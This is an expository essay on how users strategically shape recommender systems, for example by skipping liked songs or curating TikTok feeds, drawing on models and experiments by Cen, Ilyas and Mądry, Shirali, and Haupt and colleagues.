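People who earn their living through a platform may have to give up money to change later recommendations. One example in Cen, Ilyas and Mądry is an Uber driver who can accept a ride, reject it, or accept and then cancel it. A driver who rejects a £7 ride in the hope of better offers loses £7 unless another passenger turns up. For the rejection to be worthwhile, later rides must bring in at least that much extra, after discounting.

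She may also risk a penalty, whose expected cost is its size multiplied by its probability. If she believes that cancelling a ride carries a 2% chance of a suspension that would cost her £400, this adds £8 to the £7 she has already given up. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry cite a report that drivers cancelled low-paying rides they would normally have accepted, because they had learned that Uber's algorithm didn't penalise excessive cancellations. A credible threat of suspension might have stopped them without any change in the fares.

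Some actions require giving up almost nothing now. Clicking "like" or "dislike" after hearing a song doesn't change how it sounded, so *c* is zero in the break-even condition. Any improvement in later recommendations therefore justifies the click, even for a very impatient listener. Under the myopic policy she could press either button, since both are equally good now.

A forward-looking listener should start with the action that gives up the least now, as long as she thinks it will work. She has a reason to skip a song she likes only if she thinks that withholding a "like" won't be enough. Pressing "dislike" may give up nothing now, but if she does it to a song she likes in order to avoid similar ones, the service may never play her that song again. That loss comes later, so it should be subtracted from the later gains.

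### When impulse gets in the way

The listener in these examples has complete control over her behaviour, but many people on social media do not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare scrolling to eating potato chips at a party. A guest finishes the bowl and the host refills it, although the guest may have wanted it taken away. They treat a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", and count only the deliberate one's preferences as what she really wants. When an item appeals to her impulses, she goes straight on to the next, and she considers leaving only when one doesn't. If each one-minute clip has a 90% chance of appealing to her impulses, she will watch ten clips on average before she considers stopping, compared with four if the chance is 75%.

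Ali Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* builds on this model and examines what such a user must do to get the recommendations she wants. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real users. The user decides deliberately whether to accept a recommendation, but once she accepts, impulse determines how long she stays. The algorithm's objective is to maximise the total time she spends.

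In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are absorbing but distracting. Other listeners open the app to hear that singer, and she may well do the same that evening. In a second example, a chatbot's owner charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer looking for a quick answer does not, but the owner earns more from a long one in either case.

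Suppose people listen to the singer for 10 minutes on average and to calm music for 4. If the working listener always accepts both, the service gets more of her time by playing the singer. If she accepts the singer with probability *f*, the service can expect 10*f* minutes from the singer and 4 from calm music. Calm music is the better choice for the service only when *f* is below 0.4, so she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time to change what it plays. If she refused half the time, she would lose some enjoyment and the service would still play the singer. Shirali assumes that nobody does this.

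The general rule is *f* < *α*(*a*)/*α*(*b*), where *a* is the tempting item, *b* is the item she values more, and 1/*α* is her average stay with each. If she stays an average of 10 minutes with *a* and 4 minutes with *b*, the values of *α* are 0.1 and 0.25, so the rule becomes *f* < 0.4.

The rule applies once the algorithm has identified the kind of listener. At the start of a session it has only the proportion of each kind in the population, and it revises its estimate after each acceptance or refusal. Suppose 30% of listeners want calm music and always refuse the singer, while 70% want the singer but would accept either. An algorithm that optimises only the next recommendation opens with the singer, because this gains 6 minutes from each listener in the larger group and loses 4 from each in the smaller, an average gain of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 minutes.

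The algorithm would open with calm music if the people who wanted it outnumbered the others by more than three to two. The listener would then get what she wanted without refusing anything, because the algorithm already accounts for her refusals and never offers her the singer. Shirali calls the acceptance rates that achieve this the "steerable set". When her group is too small, the set is empty, and she has to refuse recommendations to get better ones.

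### The critical horizon

When the steerable set is empty, the service opens with the singer whatever she does. If she accepts, the service has no reason to change and keeps playing the singer. If she refuses even once, her refusal shows that she hasn't come for the singer, because people who come for the singer always accept. The service then switches to calm music and stays there.

Let *r*(*a*) be her enjoyment of the singer while she is working and *r*(*b*) her enjoyment of calm music. Refusing costs *r*(*a*) once and gains *r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*) at every later step. Putting these into the break-even condition gives the threshold in Shirali's theorem, which is that she should refuse if

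*γ* > *r*(*a*)/*r*(*b*).

Shirali also expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. She should refuse if

1/(1 − *γ*) > *r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)).

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 5, she needs a horizon of more than 2 recommendations. If the singer is worth 8, she needs more than 5, and if the singer is worth 9.5, more than 20. Content that is almost as good as what she wants is the hardest to get rid of, though she also loses least by putting up with it. The 10 minutes and the 4 minutes don't appear in the formula. They help to determine what the service plays if she does nothing, but the horizon she needs for refusing to be worthwhile depends only on how much she values each kind of music.

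The proof works out what each acceptance rate *f* is worth to her when the service is offering the singer:

value = [*f* *r*(*a*) + *γ*(1 − *f*) *r*(*b*)/(1 − *γ*)] ÷ (1 − *γf*).

Whether this rises or falls with *f* depends only on whether *r*(*a*) is larger or smaller than *γr*(*b*), so her best choice is always to accept or always to refuse, unless the two are equal. While she keeps accepting, she faces the same decision each time the service offers the singer, so if refusing is ever worthwhile, it is worthwhile at once. With *γ* = 0.9 and enjoyments of 8 and 10, always accepting is worth 80 and always refusing is worth 90. Accepting 30% of the time is worth about 89.6, slightly less than always refusing, because it delays the switch to calm music.

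A listener who falls short of the threshold keeps losing. Suppose the two kinds of music are again worth 8 and 10 to her, and she discounts the future too heavily to refuse a recommendation. Over 100 recommendations she gets 800, where one refusal at the start would have given her 990. The gap grows by 2 with every further recommendation. A listener with a longer horizon gives up the value of only one recommendation, however long she goes on listening. This is why Shirali describes the horizon as the "burden" that such a system places on its users.

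The listener probably has to give up more than the formula suggests, because one refusal is rarely enough to change the recommendations. Shirali assumes that the algorithm knows how each kind of listener behaves, and that people who want the singer never refuse. In practice they sometimes refuse for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. If the service needed three refusals in a row before it switched, the condition in the example would become *γ*³ > 0.8. She would then need a discount factor above about 0.93 and a horizon of about 14 recommendations instead of 5. The model also holds her interests fixed only for a single session. If the service starts afresh each time, she has to refuse again in every session, and with enjoyments of 8 and 10, refusing isn't worthwhile in a session of five recommendations or fewer, however patient she is.

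Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and can decide calmly whether to begin. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users can move on to the next clip on impulse, before deciding whether to watch it. This fits autoplay, where it is hard to refuse a video because it has already started. An easier way to signal a lack of interest, such as a button, would shorten the horizon users need.

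A user who can't steer the recommendations can still stop using the service. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that her deliberate side decides whether to visit, taking into account the time she will waste on impulse. Suppose each clip she wants is worth 1.5 to her, the time it takes is worth 1, and she wants five clips on average. A visit would be worth 2.5 if she could leave when she had had enough. If each clip after that point has a 50% chance of leading her to watch another, as does the last one she wanted, she watches one unwanted clip on average and the visit is worth 1.5. If the operator makes the clips more tempting and the chance rises to 70%, she watches about 2.3 unwanted clips. Her average visit grows from 6 clips to 7.3, but it is barely worthwhile. At 75% she would watch three unwanted clips, so she stops visiting because she is better off staying away.

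## What does the model learn when its users behave this way?

When a forward-looking user skips things she likes, the operator may misjudge her taste. The mistake affects what she sees next and sometimes what other people see, because the operator applies the same rules to everybody. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, modelled the effect on other users. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry asked what happens when an operator gathers data under one algorithm and uses it to judge another.

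### Taking behaviour at face value

In the model of Haupt and colleagues, the platform first commits to a policy, a rule for deciding what to recommend to each user based on what she has consumed. During the cold start, each user then chooses what to consume from a random mix of content. In the recommendation phase, the platform chooses one type of content for her and keeps recommending it. The researchers acknowledge that real services never stop learning, but separating the phases makes the incentives easier to see.

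A user likes a proportion *θ<sub>j</sub>* of the items of type *j*, and the cold start shows that type with frequency *p<sub>j</sub>*. She chooses the proportion *a<sub>j</sub>* that she will consume. Consuming an item she likes is worth 1 to her, consuming one she dislikes is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. Her expected utility from the cold start is the sum, over all types *j*, of

*p<sub>j</sub>*(2 min{*θ<sub>j</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*} − *a<sub>j</sub>*).

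Suppose a user likes 90% of jazz tracks. Playing only those earns her 0.9 per jazz track on offer, playing every jazz track earns her 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and playing none earns her nothing. A myopic user therefore consumes exactly what she likes, which one can call honest consumption. In the recommendation phase, a user gets *wθ<sub>x</sub>*, where *x* is the type the platform assigns her and *w* is the weight of the future, equal to *δ*/(1 − *δ*) for a discount factor *δ*.

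The platform's payoff is the same as the user's, so it has no incentive to exploit anyone. In what Haupt and colleagues call a naive platform equilibrium, the platform mistakenly assumes that everyone consumes honestly, infers their tastes from their records, and chooses the policy that would be best for people with those tastes. Each user knows the policy and picks the plan that is best for her over both phases. The resulting records match what the platform expected, so they never contradict its assumption.

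A platform could instead anticipate how users will respond and choose its policy accordingly. Haupt and colleagues prove that total welfare would then be at least as high. But the platform would need to know how tastes are really distributed, and it can't learn that from records of behaviour that users have adjusted to influence it.

### A minority that avoids the mainstream

Haupt and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with three types of content, which are shown equally often during the cold start. When their parameter *ε* is 0.1, users like the following proportions of each type.

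| | Majority-preferred | Mainstream | Minority-preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Minority user | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose the future has a weight of 2 and 45% of users belong to the minority. The platform recommends minority-preferred content to anyone who consumed some of it in the cold start and to anyone who consumed nothing. Everyone else gets majority-preferred content.

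In the model, the number of items a user consumes varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. A user who averages 0.3 items of some type has a chance of e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or 74%, of consuming none. An honest minority user averages 0.3 mainstream items and 0.3 minority-preferred ones. She looks like a majority user if she consumes something mainstream and nothing minority-preferred, which has a probability of 0.26 × 0.74, or about 19%, and leaves her with content she never likes. She can expect 0.60 from the cold start and 2 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.45 from later recommendations, a total of 2.05.

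If she ignores mainstream items, she gets only 0.30 from the cold start, but the platform will then always recommend minority-preferred content to her, which is worth 1.80. Her total is 2.10, slightly more than she would get if she didn't skip items she likes.

When all minority users do this, the platform infers that they dislike mainstream content, although they like 90% of it. The mistake harms majority users, more than half of whom happen to consume nothing in the cold start and then get minority-preferred content, none of which they like. Nearly all users with an empty record would be happy with mainstream content, but the platform doesn't give it to them because it predicts that the minority users among them would hate it.

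| | Total for a minority user | Total for a majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Minority users avoid mainstream items | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Everybody is honest, and unclear cases get mainstream content | 2.40 | 2.49 |
| Everybody gets mainstream content, whatever their record | 2.40 | 2.43 |

The second row is also a naive platform equilibrium. If everybody consumes honestly, the platform learns that mainstream content is safe to show in unclear cases, so minority users have nothing to fear from a mainstream item in their record. The same people and the same platform can therefore end up in either row, and much of the harm in the first comes from being stuck in that equilibrium. Haupt and colleagues instead compare the first row with a platform that doesn't personalise at all (the third row), which is also better for both groups.

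### Slips in the printed example

These figures differ from those in the February 2023 preprint, which contains several errors. Its formula for the size of the minority, 1/(1 + e<sup>−(1−*ε*)/3</sup>), gives 57% when *ε* is 0.1, which is a majority. The policy is the naive platform's best choice when the minority is between about 44% and half of all users, so the example above uses 45%.

In the preprint, minority users also consume every minority-preferred item, including the 10% they dislike. Under the printed policy, consuming the disliked items only lowers a user's total, from 2.10 to 2.07. She will get minority-preferred content as long as she avoids mainstream items, even if her record is empty. The preprint's calculation treats her as recognised only if she has consumed at least one minority-preferred item, which the policy doesn't require. Majority users, whom the preprint describes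 as honest, would gain a trivial amount (less than 0.002) by consuming the few mainstream items they dislike.

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) again considers a minority and a majority, and defines the minority as less than half. But it takes errors in measuring taste as given and doesn't model how users respond, so it doesn't fix the earlier example.

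The exaggeration the preprint describes can still arise under other assumptions. Suppose a minority user likes 80% of mainstream items instead of 90%, and the platform gives mainstream content to unclear cases. She now has something to gain from being recognised, and consuming a few minority-preferred items she dislikes makes this more likely. With these numbers, she gains from doing this only if the future has a weight above about 13.5. More generally, Haupt and colleagues prove that honest consumption by everyone is not an equilibrium once users are patient enough, provided that the platform recommends at least two types of content, nobody is indifferent between them, and nobody likes all or none of any type. TikTok users surveyed for the paper described both skipping things they liked and watching things they didn't.

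The cold start in the example is extremely short. An honest minority user consumes an average of 0.6 items before the platform makes a permanent decision about her, so each item matters far more than it would on a real service. If the cold start were ten times as long and the future counted ten times as much, she would lose 3 and gain only about 0.85 by avoiding the mainstream under the same policy. The example shows that a well-meaning platform can learn something false from well-meaning users, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

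### Does it hurt people with the same taste?

Haupt and colleagues also present a theorem about an externality, an effect of people's choices on others who had no say in them. It applies when there are exactly two types of user and one type consumes dishonestly in a naive platform equilibrium. If all but one user of that type become honest, the other type carries on as before, and the platform adjusts its policy, the remaining dishonest user will be at least as well off as before. Dishonest consumption therefore does not help others who share the same taste, and may harm them.

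If every jazz fan exaggerates by playing every jazz track, including the bad ones, the model learns that this is how jazz fans behave. Someone who plays only the tracks she likes will then seem lukewarm about jazz, and the platform may recommend something else. Each fan who exaggerates makes it harder for the others to be recognised as fans without exaggerating too.

The theorem requires that there be only two types of user, because with more, a user who moves away from one type can move towards a third. A jazz fan might skip pop songs so that the platform won't take her for a pop fan, and end up looking like somebody who listens only to classical music.

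A small change to the example shows that the theorem is too strong as stated, even with two types. If minority users like 50% of mainstream items and everything else stays the same, they still gain by avoiding the mainstream (2.10, against 2.06 for honesty), and the platform's policy is still its best choice. If they all become honest, the platform starts giving mainstream content to people with empty records, which is worse for minority users than the minority-preferred content they got before. Only 26% of them consume a minority-preferred item in the cold start and so get what they like best, and their average total falls to 1.67. A minority user who keeps avoiding the mainstream while the others are honest gets even less, about 1.51.

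The proof assumes that honest peers can only increase the number of records that the platform recognises as belonging to the group. This is true of records that contain a mainstream item. But when minority users avoid the mainstream, more of them end up with empty records, so an empty record becomes better evidence of belonging to the minority. This helps other minority users and harms majority users with empty records. Whether dishonest consumption harms people with similar tastes therefore depends on what users do to be recognised and on what the platform gives to users whose group it can't identify.

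Haupt's later paper helps explain why a minority would want to stand out. Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority, and the platform has a noisy measurement of each user's taste. The measurement averages 0 for minority users and 1 for majority users, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Even when a measurement is exactly 0, the platform should guess "majority", because majority users are so much more common. It therefore recommends minority content to about 46% of the minority and 2% of the majority, so this content makes up only 6% of recommendations. Haupt proves that when the noise is symmetric in this way, a minority's share of recommendations can't exceed its share of the population.

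If the noise isn't symmetric, the minority's share of recommendations can be anything from zero to twice its share of the population. The upper limit for a 10% minority is 20%, which the platform reaches if it recognises every minority user and mistakes one in nine majority users for a minority user. In his doctoral thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, Haupt (2025) points out that users may create this asymmetry by going out of their way to make their tastes clearer. The minority in the first example does this. It makes up 45% of users, but nearly three quarters of all users get the content it prefers.

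### When the algorithm changes

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model one user at a time, so nobody else's behaviour affects what she sees. They find that manipulation can help the platform as long as the algorithm stays the same. Their example is a film service that can describe a user only as a fan of horror, comedy or both. The platform gets 1 for every click, while the user gets 1 for clicking on a film she likes and −1 for clicking on one she dislikes. When the horror fan ignores the occasional comedy, her clicks rise from 0.45 to 0.79 per recommendation, so the platform gains as much as she does.

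They prove more generally that if the platform's payoff is the same as the user's, it can't be worse off with a forward-looking user than with a myopic one. The same is true if the two payoffs are always the same size but the user's is negative for some items, as in the film example. The researchers describe this as a form of coordination. The user knows that the service can't represent somebody who likes horror and the occasional comedy, so she picks the available description that gets the best result for both of them.

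The platform runs into difficulty when it wants to use her clicks to decide something else. In Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's example, the platform considers a filter that shows toxic films less often, and uses its current description of the user to predict how many clicks it would get with the filter. They prove that the platform can predict a rise in clicks when the filter would cause a fall, or the reverse, and one can construct a numerical example of this.

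Suppose the service has ten horror films, of which a user likes six, and ten comedies, of which she likes five. It recommends a random film 2% of the time and otherwise follows its description of her. The filter cuts the weight of toxic films to a tenth. The toxic films happen to be the six horror films she likes and the five comedies she dislikes.

| How she clicks | Clicks per recommendation without the filter | With the filter |
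|---|---|---|
| On everything she likes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Only on horror films she likes | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Only on comedies she likes | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Without the filter, she does best by clicking only on horror, so the service models her as a horror fan who clicks on 60% of horror films, and it correctly predicts 0.59 clicks per recommendation. With the filter, it would still show her almost nothing but horror, so it predicts a very slight fall in clicks and may decide against adding it. But if the service did add the filter, she would switch to comedies and click on 0.90 films per recommendation. The service cannot predict this because she has never clicked on a comedy.

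More detailed records wouldn't solve the problem. If the service knew exactly which horror films she clicked on and assumed she would keep behaving the same way, it would predict 0.13, even further from the truth. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove a more general result. Even if the platform has a set of descriptions fine enough to fit almost any user, and the new algorithm is arbitrarily close to the old one, there can still be a user for whom the prediction is badly wrong. If the platform's payoffs are about equally variable whatever it believes and however the user behaves, the error can be nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst payoffs it could have predicted.

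A tiny change in the algorithm can matter so much because a forward-looking user compares whole ways of behaving. When two of them are almost equally good for her, a slight change can make her switch from one to the other, which changes everything in her record at once. A myopic user doesn't do this, because her reaction to each film doesn't depend on the algorithm. The platform can make its predictions for her as accurate as it likes by using finer descriptions, provided that the new algorithm treats similar users similarly.

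These results show only that bad cases exist. The proof relies on a user and a new algorithm chosen to make the prediction fail, and the numbers above depend on an unlikely coincidence between toxicity and taste. An operator can't use either to estimate how wrong its predictions are likely to be on real data.

### When a better model makes things worse

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that describing users more accurately can make recommendations worse, because users may have been relying on the inaccuracy. Operators usually expect greater accuracy to improve recommendations.

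The fan who likes eight of ten horror films and one of ten comedies has been clicking only on horror so that the service will treat her as "horror only". Suppose the operator adds a fourth description, of somebody who clicks on the eight horror films the fan likes 95% of the time, the other two 5% of the time, and comedies 30% of the time. This description predicts her horror clicks so much better than "horror only" that the service applies it to her, even though she still never clicks on a comedy.

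The service recommends each film in proportion to its estimate of how likely she is to click on it. Under the new description, 28% of her recommendations are comedies, and she likes only one comedy in ten. Ignoring comedies no longer gets rid of them, so she has no reason not to click on the one she likes. This gives her 0.73 films per recommendation, compared with 0.79 before. She could get the service to return to "horror only" by clicking on the two bad horror films about half the time, but having to sit through them would lower her figure to about 0.69.

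The platform loses the same 0.06 clicks per recommendation. If she had been myopic, the new description would have raised her clicks from 0.45 to 0.73. An operator that tested it on honest users would therefore expect a large improvement, but clicks would then fall among its most sophisticated users.

The operator gets fewer clicks, but the user now clicks on everything she likes, so her record is a better guide to her taste. That may be a reasonable trade if the operator wants to use the data for other things. Judged by clicks alone, the better model would appear to have failed.

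### Is the data really corrupted?

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry write in their abstract that this behaviour "corrupts platforms' data", though they later put "corrupting" in quotation marks. The quotation marks are understandable, because "corrupted" is an odd word for data that has the effect both sides want. When the horror fan ignores a comedy she would have enjoyed, she is in effect asking the service not to send her more comedies. The service adjusts its recommendations accordingly, and both of them benefit.

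Haupt and colleagues compare their model to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person acts so as to teach a machine what she wants. A teacher chooses instructive examples, even if they aren't typical. Somebody teaching a child to recognise birds will start with a robin and leave the penguin for later. A pupil who knows he is being taught can learn quickly, but one who thinks he is seeing a random sample of birds will conclude that all birds fly. The naive platform makes the second pupil's mistake, so one could say that it misinterprets good data.

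This defence works only while the data stays where the user meant it to go. Suppose a film studio uses the service's records to decide whether there is any demand for comedies. The horror fan didn't intend the records for the studio and would have given it a different answer if asked. For the studio's purposes, it is fair to call the records "corrupted", because they suggest the wrong answer and contain nothing that would help to correct it.

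The minority example is a harder case because the data is misleading even when used in the service that collected it. Each user and the platform want the same outcome for that user. But users also compete over how the platform interprets an empty record, and the majority loses when the minority makes itself easier to recognise. The data can therefore do harm even when every user's goals match the platform's.

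The records are often better described as "algorithm-specific" than "corrupted", because they are a good guide to what people do under the algorithm that produced them but may be a poor guide to anything else. An operator could log which version was running at each click, but it still wouldn't know what each user believed that version did.

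## Do people do this, and what do they give up?

The models of Haupt and colleagues and of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry assume that users know how the platform works and plan accordingly. It is hard to tell from a platform's own records whether real people do anything similar, because their tastes, their beliefs about the algorithm and what it recommends to them can all change together. To separate these, Cen and colleagues built their own music player, so that they could change people's beliefs about the algorithm without changing the songs.

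### The music-player experiment

The researchers recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service for finding research participants. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average, which left 657. About 70% of them used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

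Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, which the researchers bought from the iTunes "Top Songs" of 16 genres. Listeners could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another part of it. Their actions did not affect which song came next.

To give half of the participants a reason to look ahead, the researchers told them at the start that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn each person's tastes and recommend songs at the end. They told the other half that they wanted to learn what music people in general like, and didn't mention recommendations.

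In the first session, a warm-up, the researchers told everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, they randomly divided the participants again, this time into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would now give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told the third group nothing about the algorithm.

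The experiment pairs each of the two descriptions of the study with each of the three messages, giving six versions with about 110 people in each. In the model of myopic behaviour, a listener would behave the same way in all six, because neither the future nor the algorithm affects how much she enjoys the song that is playing.

| What differed | Songs liked or disliked | Skips within five seconds | Average time per song |
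|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that likes matter, compared with no information | +2.9 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Learning that listening time matters, compared with no information | −3.0 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Expecting personal recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | Shorter |

A few words of instruction had large effects. People told that likes matter liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time matters. The abstract gives the first group's use of the buttons as 1.9 times the second's, but the averages give a ratio of 1.8, which matches the "80 percent more" in the main text.

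The fall of 3.0 is more informative than the rise of 2.9, because the message about listening time didn't mention likes. Cen and colleagues infer that people already believed music services use likes, and used the buttons less once they thought something else mattered more. If so, the group given no information was already pressing "like" partly to influence the algorithm, as its members presumably do at home.

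People who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls, such as "pause" and "back". Their average time per song was 0.2 lower on a logarithmic scale, which is about 18% if the researchers used natural logarithms. The researchers think these listeners went through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

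### Results that didn't fit

The message about listening time affected listening time less than one might expect. People who use listening time as a signal should stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, so their times would vary more from song to song, even though their average might not change. Times did vary more in the group that heard this message, and less in the group that heard about likes, but neither change was significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.06 for both). The paper's discussion section still says that people in the likes group changed this variation "significantly", which the results don't support.

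The more important null result is that the researchers found no significant interaction between the messages and whether people expected recommendations, on any of their five measures. A forward-looking listener should care a great deal about what the algorithm tracks if they expect recommendations, but has little reason to care otherwise. The messages should therefore have had more effect on people who expected recommendations.

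They found this surprising. They suggest that people who want good recommendations mostly rely on their existing belief that likes are the best way to influence a music service, whatever message they have just read.

The people who expected no recommendations still knew that an algorithm was learning from them, and may have used whichever button would help it learn what the public likes. That would be a helpful kind of behavioural manipulation, with no personal benefit. Or they may have taken the message as a request. There may also have been an interaction that the study was too small to find, since detecting a difference between two effects generally takes far more people than detecting either effect.

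### Planning, or doing what the researchers seemed to want?

Participants in experiments sometimes behave as they think the researchers expect, which psychologists call a demand effect. Telling people that an algorithm will pay more attention to likes comes close to asking them to use the "like" button. Cen and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the increase in likes, but give several reasons why it can't explain everything. People who were told about listening time pressed "like" less often, though nobody had suggested it. People who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned. Each person also saw only one description of the study, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing.

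These are good arguments against a demand effect, but the two descriptions of the study differed in how interesting they sounded as well as in whether they promised recommendations. An algorithm that will find you new music is more interesting than a survey of public taste, and interested people probably click more. The extra 3.6 likes and dislikes may therefore come from both planning and enthusiasm.

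The difference between heavy and light users is some evidence that people plan ahead. People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, while the others gave only 1.5 extra. This fits the break-even condition, but frequent listeners might also have responded more because they were more enthusiastic about a music study.

The researchers found no consistent sign that older people are less strategic, but younger and older participants may have preferred different methods. Participants under 35 added 5.6 fast skips when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.3 for older participants. The older group added more likes and dislikes (4.4 against 2.7), although that difference wasn't significant.

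The researchers had planned to base these comparisons on being under 25 and on using TikTok. Only 72 participants were under 25, so they used age 35 instead. They left the question about TikTok out of the survey by mistake, so they substituted the use of music services.

### How much enjoyment did the listeners lose?

The experiment shows that people adjust what they tell an algorithm, but it can't show whether they will make sacrifices to do so. Its clearest effects are on likes and dislikes, and listeners give up almost nothing by using them.

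Fast skips are more promising as evidence of sacrifice, because somebody who skips a song within five seconds hardly hears it. But the player chose at random from 16 genres, so the listener probably wouldn't have enjoyed many of the skipped songs. The next song also started at once. A person who spent a minute on each song would hear five in a session, or six if she spent 18% less time on each. She would miss the end of some songs she liked but get one more chance to find another, so it isn't obvious that she would be worse off.

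To measure the loss, the researchers would have needed to know how much each person enjoyed each song, perhaps from a private rating hidden from the algorithm. They could then have counted how often people skipped songs they liked. They couldn't measure the gains either, because the songs were random and so couldn't get better in response to feedback. Cen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether this behaviour makes users better off.

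In the survey after the experiment, some participants described how they try to influence their recommendations. One hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the study but loved the band and punk in general, so they gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands, and gave up nothing by doing so. Another sometimes plays a mediocre song by a favourite artist so that the artist's songs will keep appearing, which means sitting through a few minutes of mediocre music. A third leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more of its genre. Another tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube, even leaving the room while a video plays, and then goes to the subscriptions page to find what they actually want to watch. This misleads the recommender but barely affects the person's own viewing.

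The survey is less useful for estimating how many people do this. About 47% of participants described influencing or hiding things from algorithms on services they used, 28% didn't, and 25% gave unclear answers. Cen and colleagues got these figures by having ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. The 47% is an average, and the results varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also described the behaviour before asking about it, using the example of a thumbs-up given "just to tell Spotify" what to play, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

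### What people report doing on TikTok

Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in December 2022 and January 2023. They analysed 100 complete responses, all from the United States. Nearly 60% of respondents said they did something to influence their future feed. The methods they named included making sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of (21%) and using explicit signals such as likes and follows (17%).

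The survey, which the paper calls "large-scale", had only a hundred respondents. Even with a random sample of TikTok users that size, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 50% and 70%. This sample wasn't random, since most respondents were between 30 and 59 and TikTok's users are generally younger.

"Curating" a feed also includes many things people do without giving anything up, such as watching dog videos because they like them and being pleased that TikTok will show them more. They may not be manipulating anything either, if they would have watched the same videos anyway. One respondent clearly does give something up, by making sure to watch videos in the "correct category" to the end even when they are uninteresting.

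In the survey, Haupt and colleagues also asked whether people would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. This question comes closer to measuring what people give up, and it is nearly the same as the rough test for behavioural manipulation.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| No change, with no reason given | 45 |
| No change, because the feed would become less personal | 14 |
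| Would watch content they currently avoid, for example because it is embarrassing | 10 |
| Would watch content that would otherwise "clog" their feed | 9 |
| Would explore new kinds of content | 9 |
| Other | 8 |

(The published counts add up to 95.) The nine people worried about clogging are the clearest cases of giving something up, because they want to watch certain videos now but avoid them for the sake of later recommendations. The nine who would explore may be doing the same. The ten who avoid embarrassing videos may care more about privacy than recommendations.

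On this evidence, perhaps one or two in ten TikTok users skip videos they would enjoy in order to protect their feed, while six in ten do something to influence it. Both numbers are rough, but a gap like this is plausible because most of what people do to influence a feed requires little sacrifice.

The researchers also asked survey respondents what they would watch to get more sport without watching sport itself. Most picked videos about beard-cutting and weight loss over ones about dog training and a song in a historic venue. To see less make-up, most picked American football or weightlifting. More than half of the explanations relied on ideas about what men and women like. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers don't show that anybody watches beard-cutting videos to get football. But if enough people did, beards and football would become linked in the data, whether or not the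 algorithm had linked them before.

### Swiping, searching and staying away

Li and colleagues give a more detailed list of methods, based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with each of 34 participants between December 2022 and April 2023. Most participants were between 18 and 25, considerably younger than the TikTok respondents. The table lists the most common things they did on purpose to influence their feeds. The researchers didn't measure what participants gave up, so the right-hand column is only a judgement.

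| Action | People who mentioned it | Likely short-term cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a post "Not interested" | 21 | A tap or two |
| Ignoring a post or swiping past it | 20 | Nothing if the post is dull, some enjoyment if it isn't |
| Starting a new search | 19 | A little time and effort |
| Clicking on a post | 14 | A little time |
| Leaving the platform for a while, or switching to another | 12 | Whatever the feed would still have offered |

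Only two people mentioned pressing "like" for this purpose, although likes were the main tool in the music experiment. This may be partly because the music player had few other controls and its instructions drew attention to the button. The apps discussed in the interviews let people search, which is a much more precise way to ask for something. The counts include only what people happened to mention, so they aren't estimates of how common each method is.

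People who leave the platform may give up very little if their feed has already become dull, even though leaving looks like the largest sacrifice in the table. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, and the app then flooded his feed with AI content. He stopped using the app for a time, and when he came back there was less AI content in his feed.

Three participants on Xiaohongshu turned personalisation off altogether because they worried about their privacy or about becoming addicted. One of them hardly used the app while it was off. All three eventually turned it back on because the feed had become much less relevant and engaging.

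The interviews also support the suspicion that one action often isn't enough. Two people had to mark several posts as "Not interested" before similar ones became noticeably rarer. One of them suspected that the platform was cutting back a little at a time to see whether she noticed. A third had searched repeatedly for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* to see more of it. When she lost interest, those earlier searches made the series harder to get rid of, and the app kept showing it to her even after she had searched for a different one.

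A few people chose a weaker signal for other users' sake. One woman preferred to swipe past posts that didn't interest her rather than mark them "Not interested", because she thought that if many people marked a post that way, it might not reach those who needed it. She was willing to accept that swiping was a less effective way to change her own feed.

### Refusing money to train an AI

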